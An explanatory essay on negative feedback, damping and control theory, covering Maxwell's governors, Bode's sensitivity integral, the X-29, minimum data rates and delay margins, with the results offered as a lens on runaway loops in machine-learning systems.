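# Negative feedback and damping against runaway dynamics in learning systems

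## What do negative feedback and damping do to a process that feeds on itself?

Feedback occurs when the output of a process returns to it as an input. Positive feedback reinforces a change, while negative feedback counteracts it. Damping is a force that opposes motion, as friction does. Engineers use negative feedback and damping to keep engines, aircraft and power grids near their intended condition, and control theory is the mathematics of doing so. Its basic quantity is the state, x, which measures how far a variable that may run away is from its intended value.

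A public address system is an everyday example of a process that can feed on itself. A microphone picks up a sound, an amplifier strengthens it, a loudspeaker plays it, and some of it reaches the microphone again. If the sound returns louder than it started, it grows with every trip and becomes a howl. The howl levels off only because the amplifier reaches its maximum output, which engineers call saturation. The loop gain, g, is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop divided by its size before the trip.

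Learning systems contain the same kind of loop. When a neural network trains, each parameter update changes the error used to compute the next update. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its own actions, rewarded actions become more frequent and so supply more of the experience it learns from. A deployed model can change the data its owners later use to retrain it, a loop that *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) treats as a dynamical system. As a language model produces text, what it has already written becomes part of the input for the rest. AI systems also now do some of the research that leads to their successors.

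"Positive" and "negative" describe direction here, not merit. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) complain that people often confuse the two. Their example is a loop in which prison reduces people's access to finance and so increases reoffending. Some of the literature calls this loop negative because its result is bad, but in control theory it is positive.

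### When a loop amplifies and when it runs away

Positive feedback need not run away. Let a disturbance of size 1 enter the loop once. After one trip g of it returns, after two trips g², after three g³, and the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g),

provided that g is below 1. If a singer holds a note of strength 1 and the returning sound arrives in step with it, this total is the strength at which the sound in the hall settles. At g = 0.5 it is 2. At g = 0.9 it is 10, which is a lot of amplification but still a definite, finite amount.

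At g = 1.1 the sum has no finite value, and the formula's answer of −10 doesn't apply. The returning part is 1.1 after one trip, 1.21 after two and about 117 after fifty, and it keeps growing until something not included in this calculation stops it.

Close to 1, a stable loop can be hard to keep stable because small changes have a large effect. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total, from 10 to 20. The regenerative receiver, an early radio design from 1914, had this problem. It fed a valve's output back to its input to get far more amplification out of one valve, and the operator had to keep adjusting the feedback to stop the set from oscillating.

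### Correction in proportion to the deviation

Many processes grow continuously rather than in separate trips around a loop. The simplest description is x' = ax, where x' is the rate at which x changes and a is the growth rate. When a is positive, the uncorrected state doubles every 0.69/a units of time. If a sound fades at rate 1 on its own while the loop puts back a share g, then x' = (g − 1)x. The growth rate is therefore a = g − 1, which is positive exactly when the loop gain g is above 1.

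Now let something push back with strength k for each unit of deviation:

x' = (a − k)x.

The solution is the starting value multiplied by e^((a − k)t). Take a = 1. With k = 0.5 the state still runs away, only more slowly, doubling every 1.39 units of time instead of every 0.69. With k = 1 it stays wherever it happens to be. With k = 3 it shrinks, halving every 0.35 units. A correction weaker than the growth buys time and nothing else. (A very strong correction has a price of its own, and the equation also assumes that the response takes effect at once, whereas every real loop has some delay, τ.)

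A correcting loop needs a sensor to measure the state, a setpoint to compare the measurement with, a controller to compute the response and an actuator to apply it. In a heated house these are the thermometer, the chosen temperature, the thermostat's circuit and the boiler. Bechhoefer, in *Historical Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on control for physicists, dates the separation of these parts to the decades after 1900. In older regulators one mechanism both measured the state and acted on it, like the float in a cistern that also works the valve.

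Most industrial controllers combine up to three kinds of response, which Nicholas Minorsky analysed together in 1922:

- Proportional correction pushes back according to the present deviation, as k does above.
- Integral correction adds up the deviation over time and goes on pushing harder until none is left.
- Derivative correction responds to how fast the deviation is changing, which makes it an artificial form of friction.

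The integral part removes the error that proportional correction leaves under a steady load. With a constant push d, the equation becomes x' = (a − k)x + d, and the state settles at d/(k − a) instead of at zero. A larger k shrinks this error but never removes it. With a = 1 and d = 1, the error is 0.5 for k = 3 and 0.1 for k = 11.

Negative feedback is also useful in systems that are in no danger of running away. Harold Black of Bell Telephone Laboratories was trying to fix the distortion in telephone amplifiers when, on a ferry to Manhattan in August 1927, he thought of subtracting part of an amplifier's output from its input. This removes most of the amplification but makes what remains depend little on the state of the amplifier's parts. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by 1,000, and Black's circuit subtracts a tenth of the output from the input. The amplifier and circuit together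 then multiply the input by 1,000/101, or 9.90. If the valves age until the amplifier alone multiplies by only 500, the combination still multiplies by 9.80.

### Slowing a fall and stopping it

People who want to "damp" a runaway may have any of three remedies in mind, and these do different things.

One way to stop the runaway is to lower the loop gain, g. When a sound system howls, a technician can turn down the amplifier or move the microphone, and the howl dies away once g is below 1. The technician doesn't need to measure how loud the howl is. However, lowering the gain gives up some of the amplification, which is usually why people installed the system.

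Another way to counter a runaway process is to add a restoring force that grows with distance from the setpoint and points back towards it. The original loop keeps running, but the restoring force overpowers it. A spring supplies this force automatically, while a controller can supply it only if its sensor measures the state.

Friction, the remaining remedy, depends on speed alone. It is zero on anything at rest, wherever that thing is resting, so it cannot bring anything back. A ball balanced on a hilltop shows the consequence. Near the top, the slope pushes the ball outwards in proportion to its distance from the summit, and friction of strength c opposes its motion. In suitable units,

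x'' = x − c·x',

where x'' is the acceleration. Try a solution that grows as e^(st), and the equation becomes s² + cs − 1 = 0. The two roots of this equation multiply to −1 whatever c is, so one of them is always positive, and the ball always falls. The positive root, (−c + √(c² + 4))/2, is the growth rate. It is 1.0 with no friction and about 0.1 with c = 10. For large c it is close to 1/c, which gets as small as anyone likes and never reaches zero. Once the fall is under way, a thousandfold increase in distance takes about 7 units of time without friction and about 70 with c = 10.

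Derivative correction, used alone, fails on the hilltop for the same reason. It is friction by another name.

For a ball in a valley, the sign of the slope term is reversed: x'' = −x − c·x'. The slope already pulls the ball towards the bottom, but without friction the ball swings past it for ever. Friction makes the ball settle there. The usual measure is the damping ratio, the actual friction divided by the smallest friction that prevents overshoot. It equals c/2 here. Below 1, the ball overshoots and swings with shrinking amplitude. At 1, it returns as fast as it can without overshooting. Above 1, it returns more slowly.

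| Friction c | Hilltop: growth rate | Valley: damping ratio | Valley: rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, swings for ever |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.10, many shrinking swings |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1 | 1.00, no overshoot |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.10, no overshoot |

In the last row, heavy friction slows the ball's fall from the hilltop to a tenth of its speed, and slows its return to the valley floor by about as much. Friction affects how long the ball takes to reach its end point, which the shape of the ground determines.

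To stop the hilltop ball from running away, a controller has to change the shape of the ground. Adding a pull of strength k back toward the top gives x'' = (1 − k)x − c·x', and any k above 1 turns the hill into a valley. With k = 2 and no friction, the ball no longer escapes but keeps oscillating, so it also needs friction to come to rest. A system with many parts can be a valley in most directions and a hilltop in one. A direction in which the uncorrected system moves away from rest by itself is called an unstable mode, and one of them is enough for a runaway.

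The single ball is one case of a general result in mechanics. *Orbital stability in static axisymmetric fields* (2018) states the classical theorem that with any friction, however small, equilibria at the low points of the potential remain stable and all others are unstable, including some that were stable without friction. For example, a fast-spinning top stays upright because of its spin, even though its potential energy is highest in that position. In *Irreversibility of mechanical and hydrodynamic instabilities*, Díaz-Marín and Jenkins (2017) use the top to illustrate instability caused by friction, since even a slight loss of energy eventually makes it fall.

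How much this matters depends on how long the system must stay stable. Instabilities of this kind generally grow at a rate proportional to the friction, so a system with light friction departs slowly. The Trojan asteroids cluster around two such points despite the drag of the nebular gas, and *Orbital stability in static axisymmetric fields* cites them as a reason not to dismiss this sort of temporary stability. An engineer may be content with such a delay if a second remedy is on the way.

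Whether friction damps a motion also depends on how the surrounding medium moves. Air at rest damps waves on water. In the calculation that Díaz-Marín and Jenkins review, wind of speed V multiplies the damping of a wave of speed v by (1 − V/v). Wind at half the wave's speed halves the damping. At twice the wave's speed the factor is −1, and the same viscosity feeds the wave as strongly as still air would damp it.

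### The governor that hunted

In the late 1780s James Watt and Matthew Boulton fitted steam engines with a speed-sensing device that Thomas Mead had patented. Two heavy balls rotate with the engine's shaft. If the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and a lever closes the steam valve; if it runs too slowly, they drop and the valve opens. This is one of the simplest forms of negative feedback, but engines with such a governor tended to "hunt", speeding up and slowing down around the right speed, and some became unstable altogether.

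The physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out why in *On Governors* (1868). He sorted the disturbances of a governed machine into four kinds: steady growth, steady decay, growing oscillation and decaying oscillation. A good governor allows only the two that decay. Maxwell remarked that inventors naturally focused on how they had designed their machines to act and overlooked the oscillations. If they kept increasing the governing power, they generally reached a limit beyond which the disturbance, instead of subsiding faster, became a jerking motion that grew until the governor could move no further. Fleeming Jenkin built a governor with adjustable power, and it began to jerk in this way when he turned the power up far enough.

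Maxwell also separated "moderators" from true governors. A moderator, and he counted Watt's among them, resists in proportion to the excess speed and so leaves a lasting error under a changed load, exactly as proportional correction does. A true governor goes on increasing the resistance until the speed is back to normal, which is integral correction. For Jenkin's machine Maxwell derived the condition under which this works. Set the inertia of the engine, the inertia of the governing piece and the governor's sensitivity to speed all to 1. The motion is then stable only if

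Y(Y + 1) > G,

where G is how strongly the brake acts as the governing piece moves and Y is the viscous friction on that piece. With Y = 1, a brake strength below 2 is safe and a strength of 3 gives growing oscillations. With no friction at all, no brake strength is safe.

Maxwell's remedy was therefore to hang a weight of the governor in a viscous liquid. Friction works here because the governor already pulls the machine towards the right speed. For an unsteady shaft, he similarly proposed attaching a vessel of viscous liquid, and observed that it would check periodic changes of speed without affecting uniform rotation. This means it would not correct an engine running steadily at the wrong speed.

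A force that opposes the motion of an oscillating system removes energy, while a force in the direction of motion adds it, which physicists call negative damping. Jenkins (2011), in *Self-oscillation*, traces the idea to George Airy's 1830 paper on the human voice. In Airy's account, the air takes time to respond to the vocal cords, so its restoring force depends on where they were a moment earlier. A delayed restoring force can push away from the centre during part of each cycle. The swings then grow until some nonlinear limit, such as the end of the governor's travel, fixes their size.

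Delay can make negative feedback unstable. With a loop gain of g = −1.1, a disturbance of 1 returns as −1.1 after one trip around the loop, then as 1.21, then as −1.33, changing sign and growing each time. In the continuous equation, which has no delay, the same g makes the state decay at a rate of 2.1.

Pagan and colleagues give this warning to people who study machine-learning decisions in lending, hiring or policing, where researchers commonly classify feedback loops as positive or negative. They point out that negative feedback does not guarantee stability, that saturation can stabilise a positive loop, and that one system can switch between positive and negative feedback as the frequency of its input changes. They also write that positive feedback is bound to cause instability in linear systems. That claim is too strong, because the loop with g = 0.5 is linear and positive, and it settles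 at 2.

Pagan and colleagues would rather ask whether the closed loop converges, and to what, than whether it is positive or negative. In one of their simulations, a platform has 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. Users who get no recommendation leave, and each newcomer belongs to a group with a probability equal to that group's current share. They found it difficult to call this loop positive or negative because there was no initial under-representation for it to amplify. Over 10,000 steps, the second group fell from 504 users to 89 and stayed there.

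## How strong and how fast must the correction be?

In the equation x' = (a − k)x, the correction strength k must exceed the growth rate a but has no upper limit. In real feedback loops, k also has an upper limit because the parts take time to respond. For example, a thermometer adjusts gradually to a new temperature, and a valve takes a moment to open.

If a = 1 and the sensor and actuator each have a lag of 0.1 units of time (the time each takes to cover about 63% of the way to a new value), the state returns to rest only if k is between 1 and 16.2. Below 1, the correction is too weak, as before. Above 16.2, it arrives so late in each swing that the oscillations grow. With lags of 0.3, the upper limit falls to 3.3. With lags of 0.5, it falls to 1, the same as the lower limit, so no value of k works.

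### Room for error

Engineers never know the growth rate or the lags exactly, so they leave a safety margin. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's strength can change before the loop becomes unstable. In the example with lags of 0.1, a k of 4 could rise about fourfold, to 16.2, or fall fourfold, to 1. The lower limit exists because the process runs away without control, so turning the controller down can be as dangerous as turning it up. A process that is stable by itself usually has only the upper limit.

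The phase margin is how much more lag the loop can take before an oscillation sustains itself with no outside push. Engineers treat any disturbance as a mixture of regular oscillations, each with its own frequency in radians per unit of time (a full cycle is 2π radians, or 360°). Each oscillation returns from the loop with a different size and some lag. If the extra lag reaches half a cycle, the returning oscillation reinforces the original instead of opposing it, and if the two are also the same size, the oscillation continues on its own. The phase margin is measured at the frequency where the sizes match, and for k = 4 it is 36°.

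*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a NASA paper (Grauer, 2025), lists typical flight control requirements as a gain margin of 2 in either direction and a phase margin of 45°. The example cannot meet the phase margin requirement with proportional correction alone, because its phase margin reaches at most 41°, at a k of about 2.4.

### What suppression costs

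The two margins say when a loop would fail. The sensitivity function, S, describes how well it works in the meantime. At each frequency, S is the size of a disturbance's effect with the feedback loop divided by its size without the loop. Feedback attenuates disturbances at frequencies where S is below 1 and amplifies them where S is above 1, as Zheng (2024), in *Fundamental Limits*, puts it for engineering students. In symbols,

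S = 1/(1 + L),

where L is the opposing oscillation that the loop returns, as a multiple of the one that entered. If the loop returns four times as much, exactly in opposition, then S is 1/5. L is a complex number, because it has to hold both a size and a lag, and L = −1 is the self-sustaining oscillation described above. The closer L comes to −1, the larger S grows.

This makes the highest value of S a measure of safety as well as performance. A loop whose gain and phase margins are each good can still fail when gain and phase are both slightly off. The peak of S accounts for such combinations. By the inequalities Grauer lists, a peak of 2 guarantees that the gain can at least double and that the phase margin is at least 29°. The actual margins may be much larger.

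Here is the example again, with a = 1 and lags of 0.1, for four correction strengths:

| k | Lasting error under a steady push of 1 | Factor by which k can rise | Phase margin | Peak of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 8.1 | 40° | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 4.1 | 36° | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 20° | 3.5 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 1.4 | 8° | 8.0 |

Raising k from 4 to 12 cuts the lasting error by almost three quarters. It also means that disturbances at a frequency near 8 have eight times the effect they would have without the loop. A better controller than this one could reshape the trade, but no controller can avoid it. Hendrik Bode of Bell Telephone Laboratories found the reason in the 1940s. Add up the natural logarithm of |S| over all frequencies ω, from zero to infinity, and the total doesn't depend on the controller:

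∫ ln|S| dω = 0 for a stable process,

∫ ln|S| dω = π(a₁ + a₂ + …) for an unstable one,

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the growth rates of the unstable modes. The result holds for every controller that stabilises the process, provided that L falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. (If the controller has unstable modes of its own, they count too.) The simple equation x' = (a − k)x escapes, because its L falls off only as k/ω. With k above 2a, it suppresses disturbances at every frequency at once, which is why it made a large k look free. Add even one lag and the exemption is gone.

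The logarithm is negative where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. Suppose that a controller halves all disturbances in a band of frequencies 1 radian per unit of time wide. Since ln 0.5 is −0.69, the other frequencies must contribute +0.69 if the process is stable. If the controller spreads this evenly over a further band 10 wide, it amplifies disturbances there by 7%. If the process instead has one unstable mode with a growth rate of 1, the other frequencies must contribute 0.69 + π = 3.83, and the amplification over the same band is 47%. If the further band is only 1 wide, the controller amplifies disturbances there by a factor of 2 for the stable process and 46 for the unstable one.

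Lag limits how strongly a feedback loop can correct disturbances. A loop needs high gain to suppress slow disturbances well, and that gain can't drop to zero just above the frequencies where it is useful. Over some range of frequencies, the loop therefore still returns a large oscillation, but too late to oppose the original properly. An unstable process makes this worse because the controller has to act strongly at least as fast as the state grows.

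Engineers often call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down in one place makes the surface rise in another. In his lecture to the IEEE Control Systems Society, *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989; printed as Stein, 2003), Gunter Stein compared the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of any. Stein, who designed flight controls at Honeywell, complained that his profession taught the integrals badly. As a student he had met the version for stable systems once, in optional reading, and he didn't come across the one for unstable systems until 1983.

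Nearly all the dirt has to fit below a frequency that Stein called the available bandwidth. Above it, structures bend, computers sample too slowly and unmodelled effects take over, so the designer can count only on the response fading. Theorists had pointed out that the integral runs over an infinite range of frequencies, so in theory a designer could spread the dirt over a huge range in a layer too thin to matter. Stein answered that the loop would then have to follow its designed response closely at all those high frequencies, and hardware doesn't.

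### Sticks and aeroplanes

Most people can balance a broomstick on a hand, but a pencil falls too fast to balance. For a stick with its mass at the top, a small tilt grows exponentially at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length. A one-metre stick has a rate of 3.1 per second, so the tilt doubles every 0.22 seconds. Shortening the stick to a quarter of its length doubles the rate.

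Stein took the available bandwidth of a human balancer to be about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. If the person keeps S as low and as even as possible over that range, Bode's integral makes its value

e^(π × growth rate / available bandwidth).

This gives 2.2 for the one-metre stick, 4.8 for a stick of 25 centimetres and about 12 for one of 10 centimetres. Stein found that the penalty rises steeply once the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half. When the penalty is this high, L is so close to −1 that a small error of the hand or eye can make the stick fall. The same explanation applies to machines, so one with the same bandwidth would do no better than a person.

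Where the balancer looks also matters. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) describes an experiment with an extendable stick, in which readers can vary the stick's length and the point they watch. In his course slides for *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, Johansson invites students to balance a rod while watching only its base, and warns that this is practically impossible when the rod and the base have equal mass. To move the base right without dropping the rod, the balancer must first move it left. Someone who sees only the base must wait until this wrong-way movement is over to learn anything useful, but the rod falls too fast for that.

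The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. Designers accept such positive feedback because it saves the weight and drag of a tail that pushes down. The X-29's designers wanted only a slight instability at supersonic speeds, but the point where lift acts moves forward at lower speeds, and there the growth rate of a pitch error reached 6 per second. A small error doubled every 0.12 seconds, and Stein likened flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

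Stein then examined what limited the bandwidth. The motion sensors worked properly up to about 120 radians per second, the airflow behaved predictably up to about 100, and the actuators kept up to about 70 for small movements, but less for large ones because of saturation. The computers passed on signals accurately only up to 30 or 40, and the fuselage began to bend at about 40. He therefore set the available bandwidth at 40.

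To find the best achievable result, he assumed the most favourable shape for S. It rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 radians per second, the range where the pilot wants good control, then stays flat at its peak M until 40, and is 1 beyond that. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

ln M = (π × 6 + 3)/40,

so M is about 1.73, which Stein rounded to 1.75. A realistic controller close to this shape had a phase margin of 35° at best, against the required 45°. Several design teams had looked for a controller that met the specification. None found one, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. In a passage of the lecture that Grauer quotes, Stein recalled that the teams had argued for years about each other's mistakes, when a calculation on the back of an envelope would have settled the matter.

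Stein drew a rule of thumb from this that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. The X-29's was less than seven times. The rule is easier to apply to other processes when stated in doubling times. An oscillation at ten times the growth rate completes a cycle in about nine tenths of a doubling time. So if a process doubles every month, the correcting loop should still behave as designed when conditions swing up and down within a month.

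*Limitations of feedback properties imposed by open-loop right half plane poles* cites an older, seemingly more lenient rule that the closed-loop bandwidth must be at least twice the growth rate. This factor of two applies to the range where the loop actively corrects, while the factor of ten applies to the wider range where the loop's parts must behave as the designer assumed. The X-29 had little margin under the older rule too. Johansson calculates that in one flight condition its instability required a bandwidth of at least 12 radians per second, while a wrong-way response like that of the rod's base kept it below 13.

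### How well the envelope calculation holds up

Grauer went back to the X-29 because NASA had a similar problem with the X-59, an aircraft built to make a quieter sonic boom. He used detailed models of the X-29 that include its filters, actuators and control laws. In one configuration with a growth rate of 3.0517, he computed the integral for three versions of the control loop and got 9.5872 each time. That is π times the growth rate, as it should be, to the last digit shown.

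He also confirmed the figure of 40 radians per second, but not Stein's reasons for it. The limit came from the actuators, which began to lag at about 20, rather than from the fuselage, which bent only from about 70, or the computers, which were fast enough. With the basic controller the available bandwidth was about 25, and the sensor and filters cut it to 16. Adding a filter that anticipates changes, much as derivative correction does, then raised it to 40. On Grauer's evidence, the control law can change the available bandwidth a good deal, whereas Stein had regarded it as a property of the hardware that no control law could alter.

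Stein's formula was less reliable for predicting the peak of S. At the highest growth rate in these models, about 5.1 per second, the main digital controller had a peak of 2.7, while the formula gives 1.6. The phase margin of 35° matched Stein's. The formula also underestimated the peak for the X-59, but direct calculation showed acceptable gain and phase margins. The X-59 is only about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure also starts to bend at about half the frequency, so the lower instability gave the designers little advantage. Grauer concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design work.

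That verdict seems fair. Bode's integral is exact, but a prediction from it is only as good as the estimate of available bandwidth. Here specialists misidentified the source of the bandwidth figure, even though every part of the machine had a data sheet. The correcting loops in learning systems have no data sheets, so the rule of ten can only be a rough check on them.

### How much the controller must be told

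A correction also needs information, and there is a minimum for that as well. Imagine a sensor that can send the controller only a limited number of bits, each a 0 or a 1. The data-rate theorem gives the lowest rate at which any controller can keep a linear process from running away:

(a₁ + a₂ + …)/ln 2 bits per unit of time,

where the sum again runs over the growth rates of the unstable modes. A mode's doubling time is (ln 2)/a, so this is one bit per doubling for each unstable mode. Stable modes need none.

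*Towards the Control of Linear Systems with Minimum Bit-Rate*, by Hespanha, Ortega and Vasudevan, gives a short proof that can be followed with one mode. Suppose the controller knows that the state lies between −1 and 1. One doubling time later, the state could be anywhere from −2 to 2. Steering can shift this range but can't shrink it, since the controller doesn't know where in the range the state is. With one bit, the controller can learn which half the state is in. The range is then 2 wide again, and the controller can steer its middle back to zero. With fewer bits than doublings, the range grows without limit, and in the worst case so does the state. With several modes, the same argument applies to the volume of the region where the state may be, which each bit at best halves.

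*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions for processes without noise. In *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, Nair and Evans (2005) treated processes with ongoing random disturbances, where the aim is to keep the average squared deviation finite.

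The minimum information rate for controlling a single slow mode is small. The one-metre stick needs 4.5 bits per second and the X-29 needs 8.7. A process that doubles every month needs one bit a month, so in principle a committee could control it with one yes-or-no vote a month, if it always voted on the best question.

The demands add up over modes, however. Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization of a linear system over a noisy communication link* shows that each unstable mode needs its own reliable stream of messages. A thousand modes that each double monthly need a thousand bits a month. A cable can easily carry that, but a committee deciding by yes-or-no votes would need at least a thousand votes a month. If the link is noisy, the controller must also correct errors in old messages quickly enough to keep up with the fastest mode.

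How the sensor divides its bits among the modes can matter more than the total. Suppose one mode doubles every minute and 99 others double every hour. The sensor must send at least 1 + 99/60, or 2.65, bits per minute. An earlier scheme, which Hespanha and colleagues compare with their own, gives every mode as many bits as the fastest and would need more than 100 bits per minute.

Reaching the minimum rate takes detailed knowledge of the process. In the scheme of Hespanha and colleagues, the sensor and the controller both run an accurate model of the process and keep their predictions in step, so the sensor has to send only the prediction error. The theorem is also simplest for linear processes. For nonlinear processes, the same formula, applied to small deviations, gives the rate needed to hold the state at a resting point. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems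 under Information Constraints* stresses that bringing the state of a nonlinear process back from anywhere is a fundamentally different problem.

The formula gives the number of bits needed, not what they must describe. When the sensor can't read the state directly, Hespanha and colleagues assume detectability, meaning that every unstable mode shows up in the measurements. Without detectability, a high data rate doesn't help. If a process has two independent unstable modes and the sensor responds to only one of them, the other will run away even if the sensor sends a million accurate bits per second.

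## What happens when the correction comes late?

A sensor that shows every unstable mode can still report too late. The lags in the earlier examples were gradual. A thermometer, for example, starts to respond at once but takes a while to finish. With a pure delay τ, the correction doesn't respond at all until τ has passed.

A shower with a long pipe is a familiar case. The bather turns the tap at a speed proportional to how wrong the water feels, but the water that reaches the bather left the tap τ earlier. If x is the error in the tap's setting, then

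x'(t) = −k·x(t − τ).

Suppose the water has been 1 unit too hot for some time when the bather starts to turn the tap. With kτ = 1, the tap reaches the right setting after one delay. The water coming out is still too hot, so the bather keeps turning, and by the time the water feels right, the tap is half a unit too cold. The later swings shrink. With kτ = 2, the tap is 1.5 units too cold when the water first feels right, which is a bigger error than the original, and the swings keep growing.

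At some point between these values, the swing neither grows nor shrinks. If x = cos ωt, its rate of change is −ω sin ωt, which must equal −k·cos(ωt − ωτ) to satisfy the equation. They first match when ωτ = π/2 and k = ω, so the limit is kτ = π/2, or about 1.57, where the delay is a quarter of a cycle.

When the correction comes a quarter of a cycle late, it still pushes the right way as the tap moves from too hot towards the right setting. But it is strongest as the tap passes that setting, and it keeps pushing in the same direction until the tap is as far off on the cold side. The correction helps for half of the cycle and harms for the other half, and the effects cancel. With a longer delay, the harm outweighs the help, as it did for the late restoring force in Airy's account of the voice.

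Avoiding overshoot takes a weaker correction. A steady decay, x = e^(−rt), solves the equation only if kτ = rτ·e^(−rτ), and the right-hand side is never larger than 1/e, or about 0.37. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) shows that a state starting from a constant error returns without overshoot if kτ is at most 1/e, returns with shrinking swings if kτ is between 1/e and π/2, and swings more and more widely if kτ is above π/2. For a pipe with a delay of 5 seconds, the swings grow if the bather turns the tap fast enough to remove the error they feel in less than 3.2 seconds. To avoid any overshoot, they must turn it slowly enough to take at least 13.6 seconds.

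However long the pipe delays a change in water temperature, a bather can avoid overcorrecting by turning the tap slowly enough. This works because a wrongly set tap stays where it is. In a process that grows by itself, the error keeps growing during the delay, and correcting it too slowly lets it run away.

### Growth sets a deadline

With growth, the equation becomes

x'(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ).

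The correction strength k must now exceed the growth rate a, however long the delay. To see what this implies, set k exactly equal to a:

x'(t) = a·(x(t) − x(t − τ)).

The bracket is the distance the state has moved during the last delay, which is τ times its average speed over that time. The present speed is therefore aτ times that average speed, which creates a positive feedback loop in the speed with a loop gain of aτ. If aτ is above 1, any movement keeps accelerating.

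A stronger correction doesn't help. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, give the longest delay that a correction of strength k can tolerate:

arccos(a/k)/√(k² − a²).

They show that this is close to 1/a when k is only just above a, and that it falls steadily as k rises. A delay of 1/a or more defeats proportional correction of any strength. (The underlying stability theorem is older, and *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) attributes it to Hayes.)

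The formula gives the limits below for a = 1. The second column converts the delay to months for a process that doubles every six months, where 1/a is about 8.7 months. The last column is the error that would remain under a steady push of 1 if k were at its upper limit. Any usable controller must keep k below that limit, so it leaves a larger error.

| Delay τ | Delay in months | k must lie between | Lasting error exceeds |
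|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 and 15.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 1 and 5.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 1 and 2.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 6.1 | 1 and 1.65 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 1 and 1.17 | 6.0 |

A pure delay is harder to handle than gradual lags of the same total length. With two lags of 0.1, k can reach 16.2, but with a single delay of 0.2 it can reach only 7.2. In both cases, no k works once the total reaches 1, whether as two lags of 0.5 or a single delay of 1.

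The range of k becomes too narrow for safety long before the delay reaches its limit. The flight control requirements that Grauer lists include a gain margin of 2 in either direction, so the upper limit on k must be at least four times the lower one. This requires aτ to be at most 0.34, which is a delay of 2.9 months for the process that doubles every six months. The required phase margin of 45° lowers the maximum aτ to 0.16, or 1.4 months. By aviation standards, a proportional correction should take effect within about a quarter of a doubling time.

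All of this concerns delay in the correcting loop. Delay inside the amplifying loop slows the growth itself.

### How much a better controller can gain

A proportional controller uses only the latest reading. Others use the history of the state, its speed or an accumulated total, and might be expected to tolerate more delay. Adding derivative correction of strength c gives

x'(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ) − c·x'(t − τ).

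With k close to a, the loop gain in the speed falls from aτ to aτ − c, so the delay τ can be as long as (1 + c)/a. But c must stay below 1, because a sudden change in speed returns after each delay, multiplied by −c each time, and these echoes grow if c is above 1. The delay must therefore stay below 2/a, twice the limit for proportional correction.

Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved a limit on the delay margin that any fixed linear controller can achieve, however complicated it is. A controller is fixed if its rules don't change over time, and linear if doubling its input doubles its output. The delay margin is the longest delay up to which one controller keeps the process stable, starting from no delay. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) summarises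 the result as a margin of at most 2/a when the process has an unstable mode with growth rate a. For a process that doubles every six months, this is about 17 months.

Controllers can approach this bound if the process has only that one unstable mode and no wrong-way response like that of the rod's base. With such a response, the achievable margin shrinks towards zero as the response's rate approaches the growth rate. If the process has no growing or oscillating modes, the margin has no upper bound, as with the patient bather.

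A controller near the bound is fragile. In the derivative example, k has to be barely above a and c barely below 1, so a small error in either makes the loop unstable. Middleton and Miller found the same fragility in a worked example, where the controllers with nearly the longest possible delay margin had very poor gain margins and sensitivity. They describe their construction as a way to show where the limit is and advise against using it in practice.

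*An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2019) reports that no general formula was known for the exact limit on delay in processes with several unstable modes. It also notes that the limit applies only to fixed linear controllers. Without that restriction, designers can handle delays up to any maximum chosen in advance, for instance with a controller whose settings vary over time, but they calculate those settings from a mathematical model of the process.

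### Predicting past the delay

If the delay is known, the controller can base each correction on a forecast of the state when the correction will take effect. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only controllers that must also work at every shorter delay. Kunisch and Rodrigues use such a predictor for processes like heat flow combined with a growing reaction. Their controller first estimates the present state from a limited number of sensors, then runs a model of the process forward by τ.

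For the single growing state, the forecast is

x(t + τ) = e^(aτ)·x(t) − (the effect of corrections already on their way).

With a perfect forecast, the state evolves uncorrected during the first delay and then follows x' = (a − k)x, as though there were no delay. This uncorrected period can be harmful. For example, a process that doubles every six months grows sixteenfold during a 24-month delay.

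A small measuring error can then ruin the forecast. Suppose the controller is holding the state steady at 1. Without correction the state would grow to 16 during the 24 months, but corrections already sent will remove 15, so the right forecast is 1. If the sensor reads 0.9375 instead of 1, the controller multiplies this by 16, subtracts 15, forecasts 0 and so sends no correction. If the sensor always reads at least 6.25% low, this loop runs away whatever the value of k. Each extra doubling time of delay halves the error the loop can tolerate.

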